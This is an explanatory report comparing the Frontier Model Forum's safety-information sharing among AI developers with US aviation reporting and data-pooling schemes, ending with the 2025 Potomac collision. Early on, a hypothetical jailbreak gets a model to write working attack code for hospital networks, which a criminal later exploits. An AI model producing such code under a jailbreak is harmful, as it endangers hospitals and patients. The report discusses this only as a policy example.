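# Safety information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, compared with pharmaceutical and aviation consortia

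## Why rival firms pool safety information, and what holds them back

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit through which six competing AI developers exchange information about the dangers of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the Forum made public in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Airlines had tried something similar from the 1970s, and drug companies from 2006. Comparing the three helps show what competitors need in order to tell one another about safety problems, how much of that the AI arrangement has, and where the older schemes failed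 despite having it.

People who want safer AI often point to aviation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, did so in October 2026, when he told other national leaders that AI needed "incident reporting". He wanted governments and companies to share lessons from serious failures and near misses, according to *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* in The Independent Singapore. AI developers use another name for much of what he described, and the difference matters because schemes for one purpose tend to work badly for the other.

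### Sharing, reporting and response

The usual definitions come from the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among firms and others, without a particular event prompting it. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it.

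A hypothetical case illustrates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A tester at one developer finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. This one gets the model to write working code for attacks on hospital networks. The developer sends the input to five rivals so that they can try it on their own models. This is information sharing because no one has been harmed, no law requires the message, and a rival may send a similar one back next month. Four months later, a criminal finds the same jailbreak and uses it to shut down a hospital. If the law counts this as a reportable incident, the developer must notify the authority within a set number of days, which is incident reporting. Meanwhile, its engineers carry out the incident response: they block the criminal's account, repair the filter that the input got past and help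 the hospital recover.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
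| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The firm's own teams and the affected parties |

Near misses don't fit neatly under either mandatory reporting or voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum puts them mostly under voluntary sharing, arguing that a broad duty to report would overwhelm authorities with trivial notices and deter firms from volunteering early warnings. It also warns against any sharing scheme that triggers a duty to report, since firms would then limit what they share. This reasoning is plausible, but it also serves the interests of the Forum's members, the firms that a broad reporting law would bind. In slides for a workshop two days later, the Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its members therefore learn of one another's near misses only when a firm chooses to disclose them, so how much they learn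 depends largely on firms' reasons for disclosing.

### The gain from pooling and the temptation to withhold

Rival firms have reason to pool safety information because some flaws affect many developers' models at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and draws on consultations with 49 experts from developers, security groups and universities. Its broadest term, "flaw", covers anything that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has yet done harm. Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organisations, but the recipients of a report do not pass it on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw common to many models has to tell each developer separately.

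In another invented example, six firms each find 10 flaws a year in their own models, and 40% of those flaws also affect any given rival. If all six share everything, each firm hears of 50 flaws from the other five, and 20 of those apply to its own models. With its own 10, it can fix 30, provided that no two firms found the same flaw. If one firm keeps its own 10 secret while the others share theirs, it can still fix 30, so it loses nothing by withholding them.

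Sharing, however, brings trouble and risk. Suppose these are as bad for a firm as 5 unfixed flaws. If its five rivals all share, the firm comes out 15 ahead by sharing too (20 minus 5) and 20 ahead by staying silent. If none of them share, it ends up 5 behind by sharing and breaks even by staying silent. Silence is therefore the better choice in both cases. If all six firms reason this way, none gains anything from the pool, though each would have been 15 ahead if all had shared.

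*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) gives the general version for firms that share details of cyberattacks. In its simplest case, each of N firms gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. A firm that discloses alongside x − 1 others gets (x − 1)G − L. If it conceals while those others disclose, it gets (x − 1)G, which is better by L. Yet every firm prefers full disclosure to none as long as (N − 1)G is larger than L. In the six-firm case, G is 4 and N is 6, so every firm prefers full disclosure to none if L is below 20. Game theorists call this an N-person prisoner's dilemma, and if the firms play it only once, the only equilibrium is that nobody discloses.

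The true gain in the example above would be a little below 20, because the flaws that affect every firm are presumably also the ones that several firms find independently. Naghizadeh and Liu also work through a case in which firms' findings overlap, so each further firm that discloses adds less than the one before.

They also assume that each firm keeps looking for flaws as hard as before. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, dropped that assumption in a model of two firms choosing how much to spend on security. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money. But each is then tempted to go back on the deal, spend less and rely on the other's work, so both underinvest. A firm that can count on learning about 20 flaws a year for free may well stop paying for the search that found its own 10. *When Does Regulation by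 Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that the AI industry as a whole probably does too little exploratory safety research, because the firm that does it pays up front while its competitors share the benefits.

A firm may also keep quiet about a weakness because it could gain customers if a rival suffered a breach. Gordon and colleagues mention this motive but leave it out of their model. It is hard to tell how strongly it applies in AI, where a disaster at one developer might just as easily bring public anger and new regulation on all of them.

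The prediction of total silence applies to a game played once, and real firms deal with one another for years. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain full disclosure in a repeated game, because a firm that cheats this year can lose the others' cooperation next year. This requires a way to detect cheating. An outside assessor, who may make mistakes, can rate each firm's contributions, or the firms can compare their own suspicions through a common channel. The Frontier Model Forum at least has repeated interaction, since its *Membership* page asks firms to commit to three or more years of financial support.

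*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) offers a more hopeful argument. As Naghizadeh and Liu summarise it, customers may trust a firm more when they believe it is working to secure its systems, and if this raises demand enough, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share as well. Naghizadeh and Liu instead assume that a firm loses more from disclosure than it gains in trust. For AI, their assumption looks safer because exchange through the Forum is confidential. Customers can see that a developer is a member but not whether it has contributed anything, so members that share nothing gain trust too.

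### What else deters a firm

The cost of "5 flaws" stood for several separate fears. One is that describing a flaw may give away an advantage by showing a rival how a product works or where it is weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists both reluctance to help competitors and the fear that sales or the share price will fall once a firm admits to an attack. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies that support the second fear, in which companies lost market value after they announced security breaches.

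Fear of liability also discourages firms from sharing. A firm that warns five rivals in writing creates a dated record that it knew of the danger. Someone who is later harmed could use that record in court, and regulators could use it to justify a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum says that fears of competitive disadvantage, legal liability and regulatory penalty quickly destroy the value of sharing.

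Another obstacle is antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case may keep AI firms from cooperating, even where that fear has little basis. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US antitrust officials mostly doubt that the firms need an exemption.

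The last deterrent is the risk of leaks, which is unrelated to self-interest. A jailbreak that works for a tester also works for an attacker, and every extra copy is another chance of a leak. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes some of the tools the Forum hopes to distribute as too sensitive to release publicly. This risk is a reason to limit the number of recipients, but it does not justify withholding the information from everyone.

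### What a trusted intermediary can do

Firms often address these fears by using a trusted intermediary, a neutral body that holds rivals' confidential data and returns only what the rules allow. The survey *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) covers several models in which a third party combines the firms' threat data, removes identifying details and analyses the result. In a real example, 19 technology companies announced an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) in January 2001, a body through which a sector exchanges information on security threats. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how it collects members' submissions and gives back a single combined picture.

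Removing the names of people and firms from shared records, known as de-identification, makes sharing less risky for firms. In the six-firm case, an intermediary could tell everyone that 11 of the year's 60 flaws involved hiding a forbidden request inside a long document, without revealing which firms' models were affected. That spares the firms embarrassment and gives rivals less to exploit. It also makes the circulated version less useful to a plaintiff or a regulator, though the intermediary's own files may still hold the names. The intermediary can reduce the antitrust risk by screening out prices, customers and release plans, and the risk of a leak by controlling who can open the files.

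With only six firms, though, it may be easy to guess which one submitted an anonymous report. Reports also need detail to be useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version and how the user reached it, so a report without these details may protect its source but help nobody. Anonymity makes free riding harder to detect as well. If members can't see who contributed what, only the intermediary can notice that a firm has sent nothing for a year, and it needs both the authority and the willingness to act.

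Firms' willingness to share depends partly on who employs the intermediary. Felstead treats the Forum as a third party between the firms, and adds that very few details of how it handles sharing are public. The Forum may well be neutral between Google and OpenAI, but it is less obvious that it can be strict with its members as a group, since they pay for it and sit on its board.

### Four points of comparison

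Sharing schemes in aviation, pharmaceuticals and AI differ in many ways, but four of the differences bear directly on these incentives.

- What may the firms share? This is a scheme's scope. The 2025 agreement covers flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A narrow scope makes it easier to agree and easier to trust the other side, at the price of whatever falls outside it.
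- What law protects the sharing? A contract between six firms can stop them from misusing one another's secrets, but it cannot bind a regulator or an injured stranger. Only the law can do that, for instance through a safe harbour, a rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions from liability or penalty. A scheme's legal basis may be a statute, a regulator's promise or nothing beyond the contract.
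- Who checks that the information is complete and true? A firm could hand over its 3 dullest flaws and keep the other 7, and no outsider would know that there had been 10. Gordon and colleagues expected this problem of verification in security-sharing bodies, and noted that most economic models of trade associations simply assume honest members. A rival can also look for itself. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's models, as Felstead recounts, though only on models already open to the public.
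- Who may join? In the six-firm case, a seventh member with the same habits would bring every existing member 4 more relevant flaws a year and would receive 24 itself. It would also be one more place for a leak and one more possible free rider. A developer whom the members keep out, or who never applies, goes on running models that may have the same flaws, and so do its customers.

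## Aviation, 1976 to 2007: legal protection for those who report

Before US airlines could warn one another about safety problems, they had to learn of them from their own crews, who had good reason not to report them. A pilot who admits to landing too fast may be admitting to a violation, for which the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate. Airlines similarly worried about showing the FAA their flight records. Three programmes addressed these fears by limiting what the FAA could see or how it could use the information.

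### Confidential reports to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of an airline crash in 1974. The investigation revealed that different parts of the aviation system weren't sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 but decided it would learn more if another agency received the reports. That August it signed an agreement with NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, and the programme became the NASA-run system in April 1976.

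Anyone can file a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) mentions pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers, and the subjects range from near collisions in the air to maintenance records. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions before they stamp it with the date and send it back without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA after removing these details.

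Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, 14 CFR 91.25, the agency may not use these reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement. It can still act if it learns of the same mistake from another source. In that case, a pilot who has filed a report escapes the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no evidence that the pilot lacks the competence or qualifications to fly.
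- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot climbs 600 feet above her assigned altitude, and radar records it. She reports the mistake to NASA six days later. The FAA opens a case from the radar record, without seeing her report, and finds that she broke the rules. She produces the stamped strip from her report and keeps her certificate. But the finding stands, so if she makes a similar mistake three years later, a new report will not spare her the penalty.

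Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected. NASA leaves the names in them and sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to change what he called the system's "blanket immunity", which the agency had come to believe was stopping it from enforcing its rules properly. The aviation community objected at once, and he modified the proposal.

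NASA seems to have kept its promise of confidentiality. In 2011 the FAA reported no breach in more than 34 years, and in 2021 it still reported none. The FAA is not a neutral source, but any pilot it had punished because of a leaked report would have had strong reason to complain.

The reports can't show how often something happens, because they cover only the mistakes someone noticed and chose to write up. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, which probably skews the collection towards mistakes the FAA might have discovered anyway. Airlines needed data from every flight to measure how crews normally fly.

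### Flight data inside one airline

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) is the routine analysis of data recorded on an airline's flights, most of which are uneventful. By 2004, British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had done this for over 20 years. In the United States, the FAA began a demonstration programme in 1995. The agency's preliminary estimates suggested that a programme covering 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save about $1.65 million on fuel, engine maintenance and accidents. The main obstacle was fear of how others might use the data.

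The FAA's guidance for airlines, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), describes how a FOQA programme works. Every airliner carries a flight data recorder built to survive a crash. For FOQA, airlines commonly add a quick access recorder, which makes the data easier to retrieve. Some of these track more than 2,000 measurements, most of them taken once a second. Maintenance staff collect the storage cards every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits the data wirelessly after landing.

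Software on the ground then searches each flight for "events", in which some measurement crosses a limit. One event in the FAA's sample list is an approach flown too fast. Below 1,000 feet above the runway, it occurs when

airspeed > V<sub>REF</sub> + x,

where V<sub>REF</sub> is the aircraft's reference speed for landing and x is a margin chosen by the airline. An airline might set x at 15 knots and treat anything over 25 knots as severe. For an aircraft with a reference speed of 135 knots, an event then begins above 150 knots and becomes severe above 160. If the aircraft passes 800 feet at 163 knots, the software flags a severe event.

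An analyst first checks whether the event is valid, because a sensor may have failed or the crew may have been doing something unusual but legitimate. For example, an aircraft that switches to a parallel runway late in its approach will appear to have strayed off course. A monitoring team of airline and pilot representatives then reviews the valid events and decides which ones need more explanation.

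The airline can tell from the data that the approach was fast, but not why. Someone has to ask the crew, and only a "gatekeeper" can connect the flight to their names. The gatekeeper is usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, and nobody may follow up with a pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. In this example, the gatekeeper calls the captain, who explains that a controller had asked her to keep her speed up because another aircraft was close behind. The FAA's model plan allows seven business days after the data arrive for the initial review. After that, the airline permanently removes the identifying details, and nobody can contact the crew.

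The airline now looks for a pattern. Suppose it finds the same event in 36 of 400 landings (9%) at that airport over three months, compared with 2% at its other airports. Crews are unlikely to be more careless at just one airport, so the cause is probably the way controllers bring aircraft in. The airline can raise this with air traffic control or train its crews to refuse such requests. In its guidance, the FAA considers combined data like this more useful than data from any single flight for finding the causes of widespread problems. Analysts can also plot the top speed of every approach, including those below the limit, and notice if crews are flying faster before many of them exceed it.

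The FAA does not see the 163-knot approach or the captain's name. Airline staff brief the agency at least once a quarter, normally at the airline's offices, presenting trends and corrections without handing over the data. If any data does leave those offices, the airline first removes its own name, unless it chooses to leave it in. The FAA had expected more in 2001, when it based its paperwork estimate on monthly submissions. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 paperwork filing, still describes quarterly meetings, and it makes contributing to ASIAS, the later national pool of safety data, voluntary for airlines.

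So the FAA relies heavily on each airline's honesty. An airline that raised x from 15 to 25 knots would remove many fast approaches from its figures, even if its aircraft flew no slower. The agency has some defences against this. Airlines that want legal protection must submit a plan for its approval, and FAA guidance tells them to list their events and limits in the plan and to report later changes. Inspectors can also watch landings themselves, and the FAA may use what they see in enforcement.

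The number of accidents FOQA has prevented is hard to estimate. According to the FAA, the airlines that use it agree that it has prevented some, but they have an interest in believing so. The FAA concedes in its guidance that putting a value on accidents that never happened is "almost impossible".

### Action programmes and their review committees

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own airline. Their reports can include the reasons for a crew's decisions, which a recorder does not capture, and details that NASA removes from its reports but an airline might need to correct its own procedures. The airline signs an agreement with the FAA and sets up an event review committee with representatives from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. The committee reads each report, decides whether the programme covers it and agrees on a response, such as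 extra training or a new procedure.

With ASAP, the captain who landed too fast could have reported the controller's request without waiting for a call from the gatekeeper. Her report would explain the cause, and the flight data would show that hers was one of 36 such landings. The FAA's 2004 guidance recommends combining the two sources.

ASAP gives the regulator a much closer view of individual mistakes than FOQA does. An FAA member who has read the original report can challenge a weak response, which a quarterly FOQA chart does not allow. But the employee has to trust a committee that includes the regulator, and the protection is less certain than NASA's. Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots, says more than 500 aviation organisations have ASAP agreements but warns that whether a pilot who reports is protected depends on the circumstances. Tyler Conklin, a lawyer, also says the programme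 does not give blanket immunity. A cautious pilot might therefore also report the mistake to NASA, and the FAA lets organisations send copies of their internal reports directly to NASA.

### What the law protects

According to AVweb's *FOQA*, airlines and pilots had three legal fears about flight data: FAA enforcement, public disclosure and civil lawsuits. Several legal texts address the first two.

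| Text | What it restricts | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.25 | The FAA's use of NASA reports in enforcement | Accidents and crimes |
| 14 CFR 13.401 (2001) | The FAA's use of FOQA data in enforcement | Criminal or deliberate acts; programmes without FAA approval |
| 49 USC 40123 (1996) and 14 CFR Part 193 (2001) | Disclosure of safety information that people give the FAA voluntarily | The FAA must first find that secrecy serves safety |
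| 49 USC 44735 (2012) | Release of safety-programme records under freedom-of-information law | Applies only to the kinds of record it lists |

Section 13.401 came out of a dispute that nearly ended FOQA in the United States. By 2001 twelve airlines, most of them large, had set up programmes without a binding rule to protect them. The airlines and the pilots' unions had warned that they would leave unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. In April 2000 Congress ordered the agency to propose a rule that would shield airlines and their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

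That July, the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000) proposed weaker protection. The agency would not use the data for "punitive" enforcement but could still use them for "remedial" enforcement, meaning action to correct a hazard. Most commenters objected strongly, including the main airline and pilot groups in a joint submission. They argued that the remedial clause destroyed the spirit of the programme and that the FAA had to remove it to keep the industry's support.

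The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) gave them nearly everything they wanted. The final rule drops the distinction and states that the FAA will not use FOQA data in enforcement against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The threat to leave was powerful because the FAA had concluded that it could not get the same information from any other source.

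In return for this protection, an airline must have an approved plan, correct the problems that its data reveal, tell the FAA about the corrections and provide combined figures. One commenter complained that the FAA had no authority to demand data from a voluntary programme. The agency replied that the data were a condition of the protection, and that an airline could still run a private programme without sharing data if it gave up the protection. If an airline ignores a problem, the FAA can withdraw approval of the plan, but data from before the withdrawal stay protected.

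The rule does not define the exception for deliberate acts, which sounds broad. A captain who raced to the runway to win a bet would presumably lose protection. But the FAA doesn't receive data from individual flights, and under the model plan the airline can no longer link the data to the crew after seven business days. The FAA would probably need evidence from another source to know that the exception applied. Unlike the NASA system, section 13.401 makes no exception for accidents.

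Protection from disclosure took longer. The 1996 statute, 49 USC 40123, forbids the FAA to disclose information that people have given it voluntarily if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing information that helps it do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security duties. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put this into effect as Part 193, but the agency still had to designate each kind of information by a separate order. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Programs* (2002) proposed the designation for ASAP reports in September 2002. Its *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected* (2003) completed the designation for FOQA flight data the following April, more than six years after Congress had authorised the protection.

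Congress later widened the protection. The current U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* also binds third parties that receive information from the FAA, which matters when an outside body holds many airlines' data. 49 USC 44735 explicitly limits disclosure of FOQA and ASAP records. According to CustomsMobile's copy, it also covers records from safety management systems, including those required by regulation, so the protection is no longer limited to voluntary programmes.

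Because of this secrecy, passengers cannot easily check whether an airline has fixed the problems its crews reported, and must rely on the airline, the union and the FAA to check. ProPublica's *49 USC 40123(a)*, drawing on agencies' annual reports, counts 19 occasions on which the Department of Transportation cited the 1996 statute to withhold ASAP information.

### Where the protection stops

None of these texts prevents an airline from disciplining its pilots. Protection from company discipline depends on company policy and, where there is a union, on a negotiated agreement. The FAA's model plan includes a promise that no pilot will face discipline because of FOQA data, and in its guidance the agency calls the agreement with the union crucial to winning pilots' support. If the airline broke that promise, the union could withdraw its cooperation even if the FAA had kept its own promises.

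The airline can also leave whenever it likes. Under the FAA's model plan, the airline reconsiders its participation if the agency changes what data it wants. This gives the industry lasting influence over how much the regulator sees, which may help explain why quarterly briefings have continued so long. Other countries were stricter. The Flight Safety Foundation (2004) reported that non-punitive monitoring of flight data would become an international standard for some commercial aircraft in January 2005. In the United States it remained voluntary, and the number of operators with programmes grew from 12 in 2001 to 57 in 2026. Legal protection probably helped, but cheaper equipment and the savings the FAA had predicted may have helped too.

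Civil lawsuits remain the least settled of the three fears. Section 13.401 restricts only the FAA, so it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. The disclosure ban applies to government agencies, and the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, the current text of Part 193, excludes Congress and the courts from its definition of an agency. An airline that records thousands of fast approaches and does nothing about them may therefore avoid an FAA penalty based on those records but still have to fight over them in court after a crash.

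## Aviation since 2007: pooled flight data and what it missed

An airline that analyses its flight data through FOQA learns only about its own flights. If its crews keep approaching one airport too fast, it can't easily tell whether its training is at fault or whether every airline has the same trouble there. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme to pool many airlines' records. It has since grown from about a dozen airlines to more than 250 organisations. Its analysts also had access to radar records of the danger that led to a collision in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

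### How the pool works

ASIAS built on a voluntary information-sharing scheme and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government-industry body founded in 1997. Both had struggled with the volume of data, according to AeroSafety World (2008). By 2007, better text-mining software could search pilots' written reports, and analysts could link groups of flights to weather and air traffic conditions without identifying the airline or the pilot.

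The FAA assigned the work to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that acts as the trusted intermediary. MITRE removes identifying details from the airlines' flight data and their employees' reports, combines them with radar, airport and weather records, and gives participants the results on dashboards. Each airline still owns what it submits, and ASIAS's *About* promises that no other participant can open it directly. An airline can therefore compare its own figures on fast approaches, for example, with the combined ones, but can't look up a rival's.

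Under the programme's agreements, a joint executive board of government and industry representatives authorises MITRE's analyses, so the airlines have a say in what the regulator may use their data to study. ASIAS lists four kinds of analysis: studies of a particular question, searches for unknown hazards, monitoring of known risks, and checks on whether earlier safety measures worked.

*Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (Fee, 2009), a set of FAA slides, lists the governing principles. They limit use of the data to "advancement of safety" and require de-identification. The first principle appears to rule out enforcement, which the FAA's 2001 rule on FOQA data already restricted. De-identification also makes it hard for anyone outside MITRE to rank airlines by safety, which the airlines would presumably oppose.

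Even government investigators have limited access. In November 2012 the FAA (2012), the airlines and the unions announced that they would share summarised information with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to help it judge whether an accident was a one-off or a sign of a wider problem. The NTSB still doesn't get the underlying records. When it investigated the 2025 collision, it received only high-level summaries of confidential reports from pilots and controllers.

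Twelve airlines belonged to ASIAS in September 2008, about a year after its launch. The NTSB's final report on the 2025 collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), counts 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024. Only 45 of the 2024 participants were airlines, and more than 150 were general aviation organisations, so most of the growth came from outside the airlines. Membership is also a poor measure of how complete the data are. For example, some airliners don't save every type of collision warning for later analysis, which mattered in the 2025 collision.

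### From many airlines' data to a safety measure

A hypothetical example shows what pooling adds. Ten small airlines each land 20 times in a month at the same airport, and each records one or two fast approaches. If the national rate is 2%, one or two in 20 landings could be bad luck. MITRE's analysts see all 200 landings and count 18 fast approaches where they would expect 4, which is too many to plausibly attribute to chance. They add the radar records and notice that most of the 18 happened when controllers had spaced arriving aircraft closely together. The executive board authorises a full study, and the findings go to CAST.

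CAST acts on findings like this. According to slides published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, CAST's members analyse the data, agree on the problem and the remedy, set priorities by consensus, and then carry out "safety enhancements" in the United States and promote them abroad. In this case, the remedy might be wider spacing between arrivals. ASIAS would then monitor whether the rate fell from 9% towards 2%.

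Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits the pooled data with 19 safety enhancements. This is evidence that the data reach people who can use them, but the count doesn't measure how many accidents the enhancements prevented. Airlines adopt these measures voluntarily, which probably makes them more willing to take part but also lets them refuse any they find too expensive.

### The claimed 83% fall in fatality risk

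CAST is best known for an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight. That claim goes back to a target set by a White House commission on aviation safety. According to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007), the commission was set up under Vice President Al Gore in August 1996 and six months later called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that "fatality risk" fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* says CAST reported the same percentage by 2007.

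The target and the result measure different things. An accident rate counts each fatal accident once, whether it kills one person or everyone aboard. CAST expresses fatality risk in "full planeload equivalents", which presumably means that a crash killing 25 of the 100 people aboard counts as 0.25. If airlines had as many fatal accidents but more people survived each one, fatality risk would fall while the accident rate stayed the same.

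Serious crashes are also so rare that the choice of years greatly affects any comparison. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over those 23 years, together equivalent to losing 13.9 full planeloads of people. That is about 0.6 a year, so a single crash with no survivors adds more than the average year's total. The White House commission set its target during what Matthews calls a crisis, and some improvement was likely after a bad spell anyway.

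Even if the 83% figure is right, ASIAS can't have contributed much to it. The pool opened in October 2007 and had twelve airlines a year later, when the decade was nearly over. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" alongside CAST's work. CAST's next goal, to cut fatality risk by at least another 50% between 2010 and 2025, would be a better test because ASIAS was running throughout that period. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the data from that of newer aircraft.

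### What the auditors found

The Transportation Department's inspector general has audited ASIAS twice, and the recurring issue is who may use the data. Guzzetti (2012), the department's assistant inspector general for aviation, wrote in the notice opening the first audit that most FAA and industry representatives had limited access because airlines worried about their proprietary data.

The audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Guzzetti, 2013), was published on 18 December 2013. It found that inspectors' access and the system's more advanced capabilities both remained limited. In its coverage of the audit, the Washington Times (2013) reported that the FAA didn't let its inspectors look at the confidential data, that most of them therefore didn't use the system, and that the agency was still "years away" from using it to predict problems. The FAA had repeatedly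 postponed its deadline for predictive use.

Keeping inspectors out was one of the conditions for the airlines' cooperation, but it doesn't justify withholding national trends from them. If inspectors knew that fast approaches were becoming more common across the country, they could look for them at the airlines they oversee, without seeing any airline's confidential records.

Congress ordered a follow-up audit in 2018. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the audit was meant to assess the FAA's progress in improving ASIAS, and HSToday reports that the auditors found progress since 2013. Both audits examined how well the FAA was building and using the system, but neither could determine whether people would act when the data indicated a particular danger.

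In late 2017, several Asia-Pacific governments and airlines began a data-sharing project modelled on ASIAS, also with MITRE's support. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* gives the membership as four nations and 12 industry organisations. So governments and airlines outside the United States will accept this kind of arrangement, at least when the same intermediary helps run it. MITRE also repeats the claim that ASIAS dramatically improved US airline safety, but it has an interest in that claim because it operates ASIAS.

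### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the airplane and the three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 cross that bank, and on the standard approach they would pass only about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the shoreline, or less if it drifted out over the water. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see the airplanes and stay clear of them. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller that he had the airplane in sight, but he was probably looking at the wrong lights. His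 altimeter probably also read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have thought they were within the limit.

The NTSB then searched the existing safety records for earlier close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. It found them in nearly every system it checked.

| Record | Period | Airplane–helicopter events near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines (ASAP) | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls | The airlines and ASIAS |
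| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports of close calls | The public |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls | The FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Airlines' flight data (FOQA) | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 collision warnings and 78 instructions to climb or descend | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS |
| Radar data in the FAA's risk-detection system | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
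| Radar data in the FAA's traffic-analysis system | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet | The FAA's air traffic arm |

The 15,214 encounters, about 390 a month, made up 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the airport in that period. Not all were near misses, and radar can't show whether a helicopter pilot had the airplane in view and was keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. In 85 cases, about two a month, the two aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. ASIAS analysts worked out the total only after the crash, from data already on file. Even then the counting was difficult, and Price (2026) notes in a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, that the first estimates conflicted with later ones.

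Some of the written reports showed a risk on their own, without anyone having to count incidents. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA about passing over a helicopter roughly 300 feet below while landing at the airport. Air traffic control had given no warning. The pilot asked for better separation from the helicopters flying along the river, and suggested timing the approaches to avoid them.

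### Why no one acted

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns the crew about nearby traffic and then, if the aircraft keep converging, instructs them to climb or descend. ASIAS analysts had used these instructions to identify some risk near two of the Potomac bridges. But the system gives no such instructions to a landing airplane below 900 feet, so they had no such data from close to the runway, where the collision happened. The traffic warnings do continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record them for FOQA.

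The same gap made the airport look safer than most. Near Reagan National, crews received 13.9 climb-or-descend instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th among 257. The radar data didn't have this gap, and ASIAS analysts could have monitored them for close encounters but didn't.

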